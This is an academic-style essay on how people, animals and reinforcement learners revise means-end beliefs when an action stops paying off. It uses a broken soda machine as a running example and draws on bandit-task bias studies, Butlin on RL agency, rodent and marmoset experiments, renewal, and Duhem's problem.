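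Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, doubt that this correction is enough. For each participant in ten published experiments, they simulated a learner that repeated choices out of perseveration but learned equally from good and bad news. When they fitted the simulated choices with the model that allows for both perseveration and unequal learning rates, it still showed a bias in nearly every experiment. In one of the tasks, this false bias persisted until they had simulated about 7,000 trials, whereas the real experiments usually had 200 to 400.

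So they used a stricter test, comparing how biased the real participants and their simulated counterparts looked. The real participants looked more biased in five of the ten experiments, or in four when bias is measured relative to the overall learning rate. Across all ten experiments taken together, they were more biased on both measures.

Godara's explanation is instead that learning slows as evidence builds up. When he fitted the usual constant-rate model to simulated Bayesian learners, who treat good and bad news alike, it showed the same biases that researchers find in people. This happens because Bayesian learners seldom switch between options. Their first few outcomes push the two estimates apart, and the shrinking learning rate then keeps them apart, so the learner tends to stay with one option. A constant-rate model can match such infrequent switching only by giving extra weight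 to news that confirms the choice. Human data provide some support for this explanation. *Learning From Success or Failure?* found a clear positivity bias with constant learning rates, and none when the rates could change over time.

Godara also refitted human choices from the 2017 study. The Bayesian model described most participants best when models were penalised for having more adjustable parameters; otherwise, the model with unequal rates did. He is right not to conclude from this that people are Bayesians, since the result depends on how heavily one penalises complexity.

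People's initial expectations also affect the estimated learning rates. Modellers often set these expectations to zero, as *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* does. Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and learns from every outcome at a rate of 0.2, so one success takes them to 0.6. A model that assumes they started at 0 would need a learning rate of 0.6 to reach the same value, three times the true rate. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* notes that researchers have not agreed on the direction of the asymmetry.

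None of the methods in these studies is decisive on its own, but a modest bias towards good news seems likely in bandit tasks, smaller and less general than the early work suggested. Even the stricter test used simulated counterparts with constant learning rates, so it does not rule out that some of the remaining bias comes from learning that slows down.

The explanations also differ in what they imply about a person who keeps putting money into a dead machine. If the person learns too little from bad news, they overestimate the machine. If they are persevering, they may have the right estimate and pay anyway. If they are a Bayesian with long experience, their estimate is reasonable given what they have seen, but slow to change. Godara suggests testing the first explanation against the third by ending a bandit task with a choice between a familiar option and a new one. The new option's payout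 rate would lie between the values the person should assign to the familiar option under each explanation.

Learning less from failure need not be a mistake. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated populations of 1,000 learners over 200 generations, removing the worst 5% and duplicating the best 5% each time. When reward probabilities were stable, a bias towards learning from good news evolved in every environment except the richest, where the two options gave rewards 45% and 95% of the time. In that environment, a bias towards learning from bad news evolved in 64% of the simulations. They explain that it is generally better to learn more from whichever outcome is rarer. If that carries over to a machine that works four times in five, its user should learn more from its failures than from its successes.

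Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz likewise found in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* that simulated learners with a confirmation bias could earn more than unbiased ones. But Godara notes that such comparisons assume constant learning rates. They show that a bias can beat a fixed, equal rate, but not whether it would beat a rate that falls as evidence accumulates.

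### What happens when the last link in a chain breaks

Getting a soda usually takes more than one step. Suppose the machine is in the basement, and the effort of walking there counts as −1. While the machine works, paying has its usual pull of 5, so the walk is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Then the machine breaks, and paying no longer gets the person a soda.

A model-based learner stores what leads to what and uses this to calculate the value of a plan. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of R-Max, an algorithm with one table for the state expected after each action and another for the reward expected in each state. R-Max looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. If a person who plans like this hears that the machine is broken, they change one entry, the success probability, from 0.8 to 0. Paying is now worth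 −3. The best choice in the basement is to keep the coins, so the walk is worth −1 and the person stays upstairs.

A model-free learner stores a value for each action, but not what the action leads to. Butlin's example here is Q-learning, which corrects the stored values by this error:

**error = reward + value of the best next action − stored value of the action just taken**

The full rule also multiplies the value of the next action by a discount for delay, which we can leave out. Butlin explains that the rule passes credit back along a chain of actions. When the person first gets a soda in the basement, paying gains value. On later trips the walk gains value too, because it leads to a place where they can do something valuable. If paying stops producing a soda, paying loses value first, and the walk loses value on later trips.

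The first walk after the breakdown produces no error because the person arrives in the basement as expected, and paying there still has a stored value of 5. They then lose their coins, which counts as a reward of −3. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of paying falls to 5 + 0.2 × (−3 − 5) = 3.4. The walk's value doesn't fall until the second trip, when an error of −1 + 3.4 − 4 = −1.6 lowers it to 3.68.

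| Trips since the machine died | Stored value of the walk | Stored value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 3.68 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.90 | −0.38 |
| 6 | 1.32 | −0.38 |
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.38 |

After five trips the person has given up on paying, as in the earlier calculation. But the walk still has a stored value of 1.90, so they go down to the basement five more times and come back up without paying. If they were purely model-free, a notice upstairs would not prevent these trips, because they would have stored nothing about the machine that the notice could correct.

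A model-based learner who had seen no notice would also have to lose some coins. If they learned at the same rate of 0.2, their estimate of the machine would fall to 0.33 after four losses. Paying would then be worth 0.28, too little to make up for the walk, so they would stop going after four trips, compared with ten for the model-free learner. Some model-free methods lower the value of earlier actions sooner. Monte Carlo control, which Butlin also describes, averages the total reward that followed each action, so the first lost coin lowers the value of the walk as well as the payment.

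In the earlier comparison between a woman who reads a notice on the machine and a woman who loses five coins to it, model-based learning should make both women lose interest in paying, while model-free learning should have this effect only on the second. A person's desire could therefore disappear at once, as Hume expected, or fade as Railton described, depending on which kind of learning produced it.

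Many animals seem to have both kinds. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) describes a goal-directed system that can switch to another action as soon as an outcome loses its value, and a habit system that switches only after considerable experience of failure. Shea and colleagues treat the contrast between model-based and model-free learning as one possible way to draw this distinction. Some of their evidence for a stored model comes from a 1929 study of rats in a maze. Rats that had explored the maze without any reward went straight to the food on their first run after discovering it, while rats that hadn't explored the maze took several trials to learn the route. A later study recorded brain cells that become active when a rat is in a particular place. Before the rats chose a route, cells for places along one path became active, then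 cells for places along the other, as if the rats were considering each option in turn. Shea and colleagues call this preliminary evidence.

A planner with a model still needs prediction errors, because it also has to learn how much to want things. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a forum post about brains and artificial intelligence, imagines a planning agent with a "demon" that edits her desires. If she has 10 points of desire for something and it brings −5 points of reward, the demon lowers the desire. But the demon doesn't understand the world, so it might adjust the appeal of whatever she is thinking about. Unlike Railton's account, this picture gives a reason to expect that a person who is thinking about soda when the machine takes their coins might want soda a little less afterward, even though nothing was wrong with the soda.

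### Does learning from consequences make something an agent?

Butlin cites this ability to pass credit along a chain as a reason to count some artificial systems as agents, in a minimal sense that doesn't require emotions or reflection on one's motives. He contrasts reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, with supervised learning, in which it receives the correct answer after each output. Both learners in the basement example use reinforcement learning. AlexNet, an image classifier, was trained with supervised learning. For each training picture, it assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories, received the right label, and adjusted its connections to do better.

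Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action requires a certain kind of learning. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has an internal state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns to peck when it is in that state partly because of the correlation. Butlin points out that AlexNet meets this condition too. It has internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learns to answer "panda" because of the correlation, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

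Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the learning, and the learning must serve to increase a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction. The model-free learner in the basement example meets this condition, because the walk itself brings no reward and the person learned to take it because of what they could do when they got there. AlexNet doesn't meet it, because its answer for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training method would take no account of such an effect if there were one. For the same reason, Butlin denies that a language model trained only to predict the next word is an agent, though he notes that engineers further train some language models with reinforcement learning.

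Butlin thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. He denies that a perfect mimic of a reinforcement learner, built with supervised learning, would be an agent, but he thinks a reinforcement learner is still an agent after engineers have switched off its learning. A model-free system frozen in this way would keep paying a broken machine forever. It would still be an agent because consequences shaped its behaviour in the past, even though failure could no longer change that behaviour.

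Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), adds that systems which use a model to search ahead can do something we might reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for agency itself, which is the ability to model what one's actions would lead to. A purely model-free learner seems to fail that requirement.

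One objection to Butlin's criterion is that it makes agency depend on a difference that seems too small to decide the matter. He says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. A system that only had to learn whether to put coins into a soda machine would be solving a bandit problem. It would lower its estimate of the value of paying after each loss and stop when paying was no longer worthwhile, but by this criterion it would not be an agent. If the coins instead lit up a button that the system had to press to get the soda, a system that learned to pay in order to get to the button would be an agent.

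Butlin could reply that the bandit learner only finds out which output scores best, whereas the agent with the button must learn to take a step that lowers its score now because of what that step makes possible later. This difference is real and explains why he separates them. But both systems learn from what their actions bring about. AlexNet doesn't, because the correct label for a picture of a panda is the same whatever happens after AlexNet gives it. The bandit learner therefore seems closer to the agent with the button than to AlexNet, but Butlin's criterion groups it with AlexNet.

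## What do animals and people do when an action stops paying off?

A rat that stops pressing a lever when the food stops may have learned that the lever no longer works. Or it may never have had a belief about the lever, and only lost a response that food used to strengthen. In the basement example, the model-based and model-free learners both eventually give up, so giving up doesn't show that a learner had a means-end belief.

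In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a stricter standard, which they first proposed in 1990. On this standard, we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both. An action is goal-directed if it meets two criteria. The belief criterion requires the animal to act less when the action no longer affects whether the outcome comes, and the desire criterion requires it to act less when it no longer wants the outcome.

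### How experimenters test for beliefs and desires

Contingency degradation tests for the belief. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a common version. Rats pressed one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate pellets, in separate 20-minute sessions. The first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. As in the experiment with chocolates and crackers, the experimenters then gave one kind of food free, with the same 1-in-20 chance in every second without a press. If the free pellets were grain, the contingency fell to zero for the grain lever and stayed at 0.05 for the chocolate lever.

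Pressing the grain lever still produced grain as often as before, so a rat that merely repeats actions that were followed by food would have little reason to stop. A rat that is full, or busy at the food tray, might press less, but it should then press both levers less. Neither explanation easily accounts for a fall in pressing only for the food that also came free. Jackson, Horst and colleagues (2016), in *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, note that earlier experiments in rats, mice and people found a decline in responding after contingency degradation, in which the reward also comes without the action.

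Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on a desire for its outcome. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a design in which rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Later they eat the pellets away from the lever and receive an injection that makes them sick, so they come to reject the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days. All the rats can then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces pellets.

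Withholding the pellets is essential. If pressing the lever still delivered them, a rat could learn to stop because each press now led to something unpleasant, even if it had never known what the lever produced.

In experiments from Bouton's laboratory, pressing a lever earned rats pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. Whether they had trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions, rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than controls. The longest training included about 1,054 rewarded presses. But when the lever works throughout a long session, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit, and rats then keep pressing for pellets they dislike.

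### Can a failed test show that an animal has no such belief?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a claim in isolation when the claim is about an animal's beliefs, so an apparently negative result may only mean that some background assumption was false. They also thought that Heyes and Dickinson's methods took too little account of how animals evolved and live in the wild.

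Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single test is decisive, and give an example of how one could mislead. Suppose hungry rats learn to work for sugar solution, and the experimenter then makes them thirsty instead. Their behaviour may not change, which could suggest that it doesn't depend on what they want. But it does change if they have previously had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. The rats apparently have to learn what an outcome is worth to them in a new state, so the experimenter would be wrong to assume that thirst had already changed their desire.

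*Intentionality* (Allen 1995), from the same year, warns against defining mental states too early. If chemists had defined gold by its colour and hardness before comparing many samples, they would have settled in advance what they needed to find out. This is a good reason not to treat the two criteria as a definition of having beliefs and desires, though we can still use them as tests.

Researchers disagree more sharply about omission schedules, in which an animal's natural response to a reward prevents the animal from getting it. In one experiment, chicks kept approaching a food bowl even though this was the wrong way to get the food. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still believe that approaching works, because reaching food even 30% of the time could be enough to maintain the belief.

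Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked at the signal, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

A low success rate cannot explain the cycle. The contingency for pecking was 0 − 1 = −1, and each meal that arrived without a peck was further evidence that pecking didn't bring food. If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecks brought food, those meals should have discouraged it, but they made it start pecking again. One pigeon's record doesn't prove that the chicks behaved as they did for the same reason, but it does show that persistence on an omission schedule need not come from a means-end belief.

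Allen and Bekoff also argued that an animal's mental states can represent the world without leading to rational action of this kind. A bee might have a map of its surroundings even if its behaviour failed both tests. Heyes and Dickinson ask how we could find out, unless the bee acted in a way that made sense given what the map represented. Natural selection can make behaviour look sensible in an animal's usual surroundings, so they want to study animals where the usual contingencies no longer hold.

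They are right that useful behaviour is weak evidence of belief. But the rats that had never drunk sugar solution while thirsty show that a failed test is weak evidence too. We learn much more about an animal when it passes both tests than when it fails one.

### What marmosets do when juice comes free

Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling one’s world*, adapted contingency degradation for marmosets, which are small monkeys. Each marmoset could touch a cross on the left of a screen for one juice or an identical cross on the right for another, in separate 12-minute sessions. The test took four days. For a marmoset that worked for strawberry and blackcurrant juice, it might look like this:

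| Day | Juice from touching, with its probability | Free juice, with its probability per second without a touch | Contingency for the juice from touching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strawberry, 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
| 2 | Blackcurrant, 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
| 3 | Strawberry, 0.1 | Strawberry, 0.067 | 0.033 |
| 4 | Blackcurrant, 0.1 | Strawberry, 0.067 | 0.1 |

The experimenters compared each marmoset's rate of touching on the last two days with its rate for the same juice on the first two. They left out the time it spent drinking, when it couldn't touch the cross. The marmosets slowed down when the free juice was the one they were working for, but not when it was the other one, so they weren't simply full or distracted. Touching still helped a little on the third day, so a marmoset that wanted as much juice as possible had some reason to continue, but less than before.

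Duan and colleagues then infused drugs into small areas of the brain, usually in four animals per area. When they switched off area 24, part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the marmosets no longer slowed down for the juice that came free. Switching off the part of the caudate nucleus that receives connections from area 24 had a similar effect. Making area 24 overactive also removed the difference in how the marmosets responded to the two juices, but it made them touch less even when no juice was free.

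Area 11, in the orbitofrontal cortex, seemed to work the other way. Switching it off made the marmosets work harder for the juice they could get only by touching, which increased the difference between the juices. Making it overactive removed the difference. Changes to areas 32 and 14, and to the border between areas 14 and 25, had no effect specific to contingency.

The result for area 32 is surprising, because Jackson and colleagues had found that marmosets needed this area to adjust when a reward also came without the action. They destroyed area 32 in four marmosets and much of the orbitofrontal cortex in five others, all before training. Both groups learned to touch a screen for two juices as readily as five controls did. But when one juice also began to come free, only the controls cut back on touching for that juice relative to the other.

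Duan and colleagues suggest that area 32 is necessary for learning what an action causes, and area 24 for using that knowledge once the relation changes. The timing of the two experiments fits this, since Duan and colleagues interfered with the brain only after the marmosets had learned the task. They explain the orbitofrontal results by the signals for juice. In the earlier experiment each juice had its own coloured signal, which could help the animal tell the juices apart. In the experiment by Duan and colleagues the crosses were identical, so a tendency to approach any signal for juice may only have hindered the animals.

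We can't tell from either experiment whether a marmoset that keeps touching has an outdated means-end belief, or has an accurate one but fails to combine it with its desire for juice.

### Why an extinguished response comes back

In extinction, the reward stops altogether, and animals and people gradually stop responding. Responding can return without a new reward, which we might not expect if their estimate of the action's usefulness stayed at zero until they were rewarded again.

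In the simplest demonstration, a rat learns a response in one chamber, A, and stops responding in another, B, during extinction, when the response is no longer rewarded. The chambers may differ in smell, wall decoration and the spacing of the floor bars. When the experimenters put the rat back in A, it responds again, although it has had no reward since it left. Psychologists call this renewal.

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) describes how responding can return even when the rat isn't put back where it first learned. The rat also responds more in an unfamiliar chamber, C, than in B. If learning and extinction both take place in A, responding may return in B, but the effect is weaker and doesn't always appear. Responding can also return after a delay or an unexpected encounter with the outcome.

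An extinguished response can return when the animal is moved to a different chamber, an effect called renewal. Bouton takes this as evidence that extinction does not erase the original learning. He thinks the animal also learns to inhibit the response, mainly in the place where the outcome stopped coming. People show renewal as well. Exposure therapy is a form of extinction, so someone who loses their fear of spiders in a therapist's office may become afraid again at home.

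Renewal can be sensible. Suppose the thirsty person learns to buy soda from a machine at a railway station, then loses several coins in an identical machine at the office. Back at the station, it would make sense to try again, because the machine there has always worked for them. If rats can reason, a rat that has found the lever useful in A and useless in B could reason in the same way.

It is harder to say what the learner should expect in a new place, because the failures in B might mean that the lever has stopped working everywhere or that B is an exception.

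### What counts as the place where the means failed?

To restrict a failure to its setting, a learner has to identify the setting. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, tested whether the setting is simply the animal's surroundings. Seven pigeons moved freely around a cross-shaped arena, 3.5 metres across, whose arms each had their own coloured light and landmark. In each session, a pigeon learned on a white touchscreen which of two new pictures to peck for food. It then went to another arm, where the touchscreen had a coloured background and pecking these pictures brought no food.

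Meanwhile, a familiar pair of pictures on the same screens still produced food. The pigeon therefore had evidence that the feeder worked and that only the new picture had stopped producing food.

Once the pigeons had stopped choosing that picture, the experimenters brought back only the original arm or only the white background. On average the pigeons made about 14 unrewarded choices of the picture when the white background returned, but only about 7 when they went back to the original arm, so a small patch of colour had more effect than the whole surroundings.

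In a second experiment, the coloured background appeared only on the screen that started each trial and disappeared before the pictures came up. This removed three or four seconds of colour per trial, but bringing back the white background no longer produced renewal. The pigeons had apparently treated the colour as part of the setting only when they saw it together with the picture that was no longer rewarded. The timing of the colour may not account for the whole drop, because all the pigeons did this experiment second and renewal also weakened with repetition. But repetition alone wouldn't explain why the background became less effective than the arm.

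A person at a vending machine could use small details in a similar way. If a red light was on each time they lost a coin, they may avoid paying when the light is red but try the same machine again when it is green.

Artificial learners can also learn to distinguish settings without any label for them. Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, trained a simulated agent to find a reward in the left arm of a T-shaped maze. The agent used Q-learning, with a neural network in place of a table of stored values, and received only images of the maze. It did 200 trials under white light with the reward present, then 200 under blue light without it. Its preference for the left arm faded under blue light, returned when the light turned white again, and then slowly faded again. This renewal did not occur when the light stayed the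 same throughout.

The network had developed different patterns of activity for the same positions under the two lights, and the earlier patterns reappeared with the white light. This depended heavily on replay, in which the agent stores past experiences and keeps learning from them. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (Walther, Diekmann and colleagues, 2021) had reported the same dependence in a simpler agent, which showed renewal when it could store 5,000 experiences but not when it could store only 150.

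Without much replay, the agent learns almost entirely from recent failures, and if these also lower the network's estimates for the earlier setting, nothing corrects the error. With replay, it keeps learning that the left arm gave a reward under white light while it learns that the arm gives none under blue. The same learning rule can therefore overwrite an old expectation or limit it to the earlier setting, depending on how much past experience the agent replays.

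### How a prediction-error rule can produce renewal

Paskewitz and colleagues show that the Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain renewal if the model includes the setting as a cue. Researchers often say that the rule cannot do this because it treats extinction as unlearning. In Paskewitz and colleagues' version, the learner predicts the outcome by adding the weights of all the cues present, and a total below zero counts as a prediction of zero. After each trial, the prediction error changes the weight of every cue that was present.

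Suppose that experience at the station has given the machine a weight of 0.7 and the station a weight of 0.1, so the person expects a soda with probability 0.8. The office starts with a weight of 0, so the person expects a soda from an identical machine there with probability 0.7 + 0 = 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first loss at the office lowers both weights by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, to 0.56 for the machine and −0.14 for the office. The person then expects a soda there with probability 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42.

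If the person keeps losing coins until the prediction is almost zero, the machine's weight ends up at 0.35 and the office's at −0.35. The prediction error is then almost zero too, so the weights stop changing. The machine keeps half of its original weight because the office's negative weight offsets it. The table gives the person's estimate when they next see such a machine somewhere else, and the pull of paying when a soda is worth 10 and the coins cost 3.

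| Where they learned, where they lost coins, where they try next | Design | Estimated chance of a soda | Pull of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station, office, station | ABA | 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Station, office, airport | ABC | 0.35 + 0 = 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Station, station, airport | AAB | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 0 |

In the last row, the losses at the station lower both weights by 0.4, leaving the machine at 0.3 and the station at −0.3. Renewal is weakest in this case, as it is in the experiments. The order depends on the station having a positive weight before the losses begin. Because some of the earlier success was credited to the station, the losses there take more away from the machine.

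The model can also explain why responding returns after a delay, if negative weights fade with time. If the office's weight faded from −0.35 to zero, the person's estimate there would rise from 0 to 0.35, and they would pay again without new evidence that the machine worked.

Adding up separate weights for signals and chambers doesn't always explain how animals behave after extinction. Paskewitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats went through extinction with one fear signal in one chamber and a different signal in another. Rats that then met each signal in the other signal's chamber were more afraid than rats that met the signals where extinction had taken place. Both chambers should have acquired similar negative weights, so swapping them should have made little difference. To explain the result, the model needs a further weight for each combination of signal and chamber,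 because the rats had learned something about a particular signal in a particular chamber as well as learning that the chambers were safe.

### Why irregular rewards make an action last longer

Animals and people usually keep responding longer after rewards stop if their earlier responses paid off only some of the time, rather than every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. It is surprising under the simplest learning rules, because they give an action that paid off more often a higher estimated value, which should take longer to fall.

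Suppose coins cost only 1, so a machine is worth using if it works more than one time in ten. With a learning rate of 0.2, a person who starts with an estimate of 0.9 stops after 10 losses, and one who starts at 0.3 stops after 5. Counting successes and failures has the same problem if the learner assumes the machine never changes. A person with nine successes in ten tries would persist far longer than a person with three.

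The order reverses if the learner asks whether the machine has changed. The probability of five straight failures is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 if the machine works 90% of the time, but 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, if it works 30% of the time. Five failures are therefore strong evidence that the reliable machine has broken, but could easily be bad luck with the unreliable one.

Suppose both people allow the same 1% chance as before that their machine died overnight. Each loss multiplies the odds that the machine died by 10 for the good machine, but by only about 1.4 for the unreliable one. The first person's estimate falls below 0.1 after 3 losses, and the second person's after 15. Both are being reasonable, even though the person with the worse machine persists five times as long.

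One difficulty for this explanation comes from experiments that the psychologists Herbert Jenkins and John Theios published separately in 1962. Their animals first received irregular rewards, then a reward every time, and then nothing. These animals persisted longer than animals that had been rewarded every time from the start. If they had compared the failures only with their recent record, they should have noticed the change quickly. A defender could reply that the animals also remembered the earlier period, when a failure did not mean that the rewards were over.

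Abram Amsel, another psychologist, proposed that frustration causes the effect. An animal that expects a reward and gets none becomes frustrated. If its rewards are irregular, it is sometimes rewarded for responding while frustrated, so it learns to continue when it feels that way. An animal with regular rewards first experiences this frustration in extinction, and has not learned to keep responding despite it. This also explains the results from 1962, since regular rewards need not undo what the animal learned about frustration. But the effect can appear after only a few training trials, when the animal has had little time to learn to expect a reward.

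E. J. Capaldi's theory explains persistence by memory instead of emotion. It holds that an animal remembers that its last few responses failed. Because the next response has often paid off, the animal learns to keep responding when it has such a memory. Animals should therefore persist longer if unrewarded trials come just before rewarded ones than if they come only at the end of a session, even when the number of rewards is the same. Experiments with rats running down an alley have generally found this. An explanation based only on the overall success rate would predict no difference.

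Bouton's experiments show that an irregularly rewarded action can be goal-directed. They also suggest that irregular rewards can help keep an action from becoming a habit, which would continue whatever happened to the outcome. When every tone brought at least one pellet, rats with enough training went on pressing after they had learned to dislike the pellets. When only half the tones brought pellets, the rats pressed less. Bouton thinks that uncertainty keeps an animal's attention on what it is doing. The difference disappeared when the signal was a lever sliding into the chamber instead of a tone, so it isn't general.

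The evidence on the order of rewards best supports Capaldi's theory, but the theory is compatible with much of the explanation from probability. To judge whether a machine has changed, a learner should consider how long its bad runs usually last as well as how often it works. Remembering that success tends to follow a run of failures is a simple way to do this.

### Is the means-end belief revised, overwritten or restricted?

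Contingency degradation, in which a reward also comes without the action, gives the best evidence that animals revise a means-end belief. A marmoset touches less for a juice that it also gets for free, although touching still produces that juice as often as before. It seems to have lowered its estimate of how much touching adds.

Extinction usually does not completely overwrite the earlier learning, because responding can return without a new reward. The ABA results could mean that the animal has only restricted its belief, so that it expects the response to work in A but not in B. The AAB results suggest that some of the loss is general, since failure in one place weakens responding in another. In the calculation above, the machine's weight falls by half when it fails at the office, and the rest survives because the learner attributes part of the failure to the office. A learner can therefore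 weaken a belief and restrict it at the same time.

This affects how we should understand Hume's claim that we stop desiring a means when we discover that it doesn't work. If the thirsty person pays at the station after losing coins at the office, their desire has not outlasted their belief that paying works. They may never have believed that such machines fail everywhere.

But renewal alone doesn't prove that a belief survives extinction. Many of the experiments concern fear of a signal, which involves no means to an end, and a rat might press a lever again in A only because A triggers the old response. Outcome devaluation could test this. After extinction in B, the experimenters could make some of the rats dislike the pellets, then return all the rats to A and give no pellets there. If the rats that disliked the pellets pressed less than the others, the renewed pressing would depend on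 a surviving belief about what the lever produces. If both groups pressed equally, A would probably have brought back the response without the belief.

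## Which belief should take the blame for a failure?

When a machine takes a coin and drops no soda, the thirsty person may conclude that coins don't work in machines of this kind. But they were also relying on other beliefs, such as that the machine had power and sodas, that the coin was sound and that they pressed the right button. These are auxiliary assumptions, background beliefs that must also be true for the means to work on a given occasion. If any was false, the person would have lost the coin even if coins do work in such machines. The earlier calculations of learning rates avoided this difficulty by blaming the machine for every loss.

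The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, described the same difficulty in physics, and philosophers call it Duhem's problem. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny, fast projectiles. The theory, together with assumptions about how water and air attract and repel the projectiles, implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem argued that this result shows only that at least one of the beliefs behind the prediction is wrong. Perhaps light doesn't consist of projectiles, or perhaps it does and Newton was wrong about the forces on them.

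Foucault was at least trying to test a theory, whereas people who buy sodas usually aren't testing anything. Duhem calls it an experiment of application when someone uses an accepted theory without asking whether it is true. For example, someone who wants to light a bulb measures the battery and relies on the theory of electricity. If the bulb stays dark, they have evidence against beliefs they never set out to test, and they have probably done little beforehand to rule out other causes. Duhem made his claim about physics, but the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to beliefs of every kind.

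An action can fail even if no false belief led to it. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* defends the principle that a belief is true under just those conditions that guarantee the success of actions based on it, whatever the person wants. Critics object that every failure would then have to come from a false belief. The paper's reply is that the principle, properly understood, doesn't require that much of beliefs. Whoever is right about the principle, a person who correctly believes that a machine works four times in five can still lose a coin in it.

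### What could have gone wrong at the machine

| Possible cause | Example | What the person should do if this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The means-end belief is false | Machines of this kind take only cards | Stop putting coins into any of them |
| A lasting condition | This machine is unplugged | Use another machine until someone fixes this one |
| A passing condition | The power went off for a minute | Try here again later |
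| The person's own execution | They pressed the wrong button | Try again more carefully |
| Interference | Someone else grabbed the can | Try again when that person has gone |
| Chance | The machine works four times in five, and this was a miss | Carry on as before |

Only the first cause should make the person give up on coins in general. If the machine is unplugged, they should avoid that machine just as firmly, but they still have good reason to use coins at the next one.

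The boundaries depend partly on how we word the beliefs. A bent coin is a passing condition for someone with a pocketful of change, but a lasting one for someone who has no other coin. We could also build the conditions into the means-end belief, such as "coins work in machines of this kind when the machines are plugged in". A coin's failure in an unplugged machine would then not be evidence against that belief, though it would refute the belief that coins always work in these machines.

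### How one failure changes two beliefs

Suppose H is the belief that coins work in this kind of machine, and A is the belief that the conditions are right. Their probabilities are h and a, and they are independent, so learning that one is true would not change the probability of the other. For now, suppose also that the soda comes if both beliefs are true and never otherwise. After one failure:

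**P(H) = h(1 − a) / (1 − ha)**

The numerator is the probability that coins work but the conditions are wrong, which is the only way H can be true after a failure. The denominator is the probability of a failure from any cause. Swapping h and a gives the new probability of A.

| Before the failure | H afterwards | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.8, a = 0.6 | 0.32/0.52 = 0.62 | 0.12/0.52 = 0.23 |
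| h = 0.8, a = 0.95 | 0.04/0.24 = 0.17 | 0.19/0.24 = 0.79 |

The two people were equally confident that coins work, and each lost one coin. The first doubted that the conditions were right, so they can mostly blame the conditions for the failure. The second was almost sure that the conditions were right, so for them the failure is strong evidence that coins don't work.

The calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false. A failure multiplies the odds of H by 1 − a, the probability the person gives to A being false. The first person starts with odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and ends with 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, a probability of 0.62. So someone who checks the power light, the stock and the coin before paying should lose more confidence in coins after a failure than someone who checks nothing. Duhem made a similar point about physicists.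 A physicist who blames one hypothesis is taking all the others for granted, so the conclusion is justified only to the extent that their confidence in the others is.

A failure is weaker evidence against both beliefs when it can also happen by chance. Suppose the machine works only four times in five even when H and A are both true. With h = 0.8 and a = 0.6, a failure then lowers the probability of H to 0.68 and that of A to 0.35, and there is a 16% chance that both beliefs are true and the person was unlucky.

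### When the same attempt fails again

Suppose the person with h = 0.8 and a = 0.6 keeps paying and keeps losing, and we again ignore chance. What the person should believe depends on whether the conditions change between attempts. The conditions might change independently each time, as they roughly would if the power kept cutting out, or a single condition might last throughout, as it would if the machine were unplugged.

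| Failures so far | H if conditions vary | Chance of a soda next time | H if the condition lasts | Chance of a soda next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0 |

If conditions vary between attempts, each failure is new evidence that coins don't work. Bad luck could explain the losses only if it occurred separately each time, and three instances in a row are unlikely. The person should stop after the second failure, because the chance of a soda has then fallen below the break-even point of 0.3.

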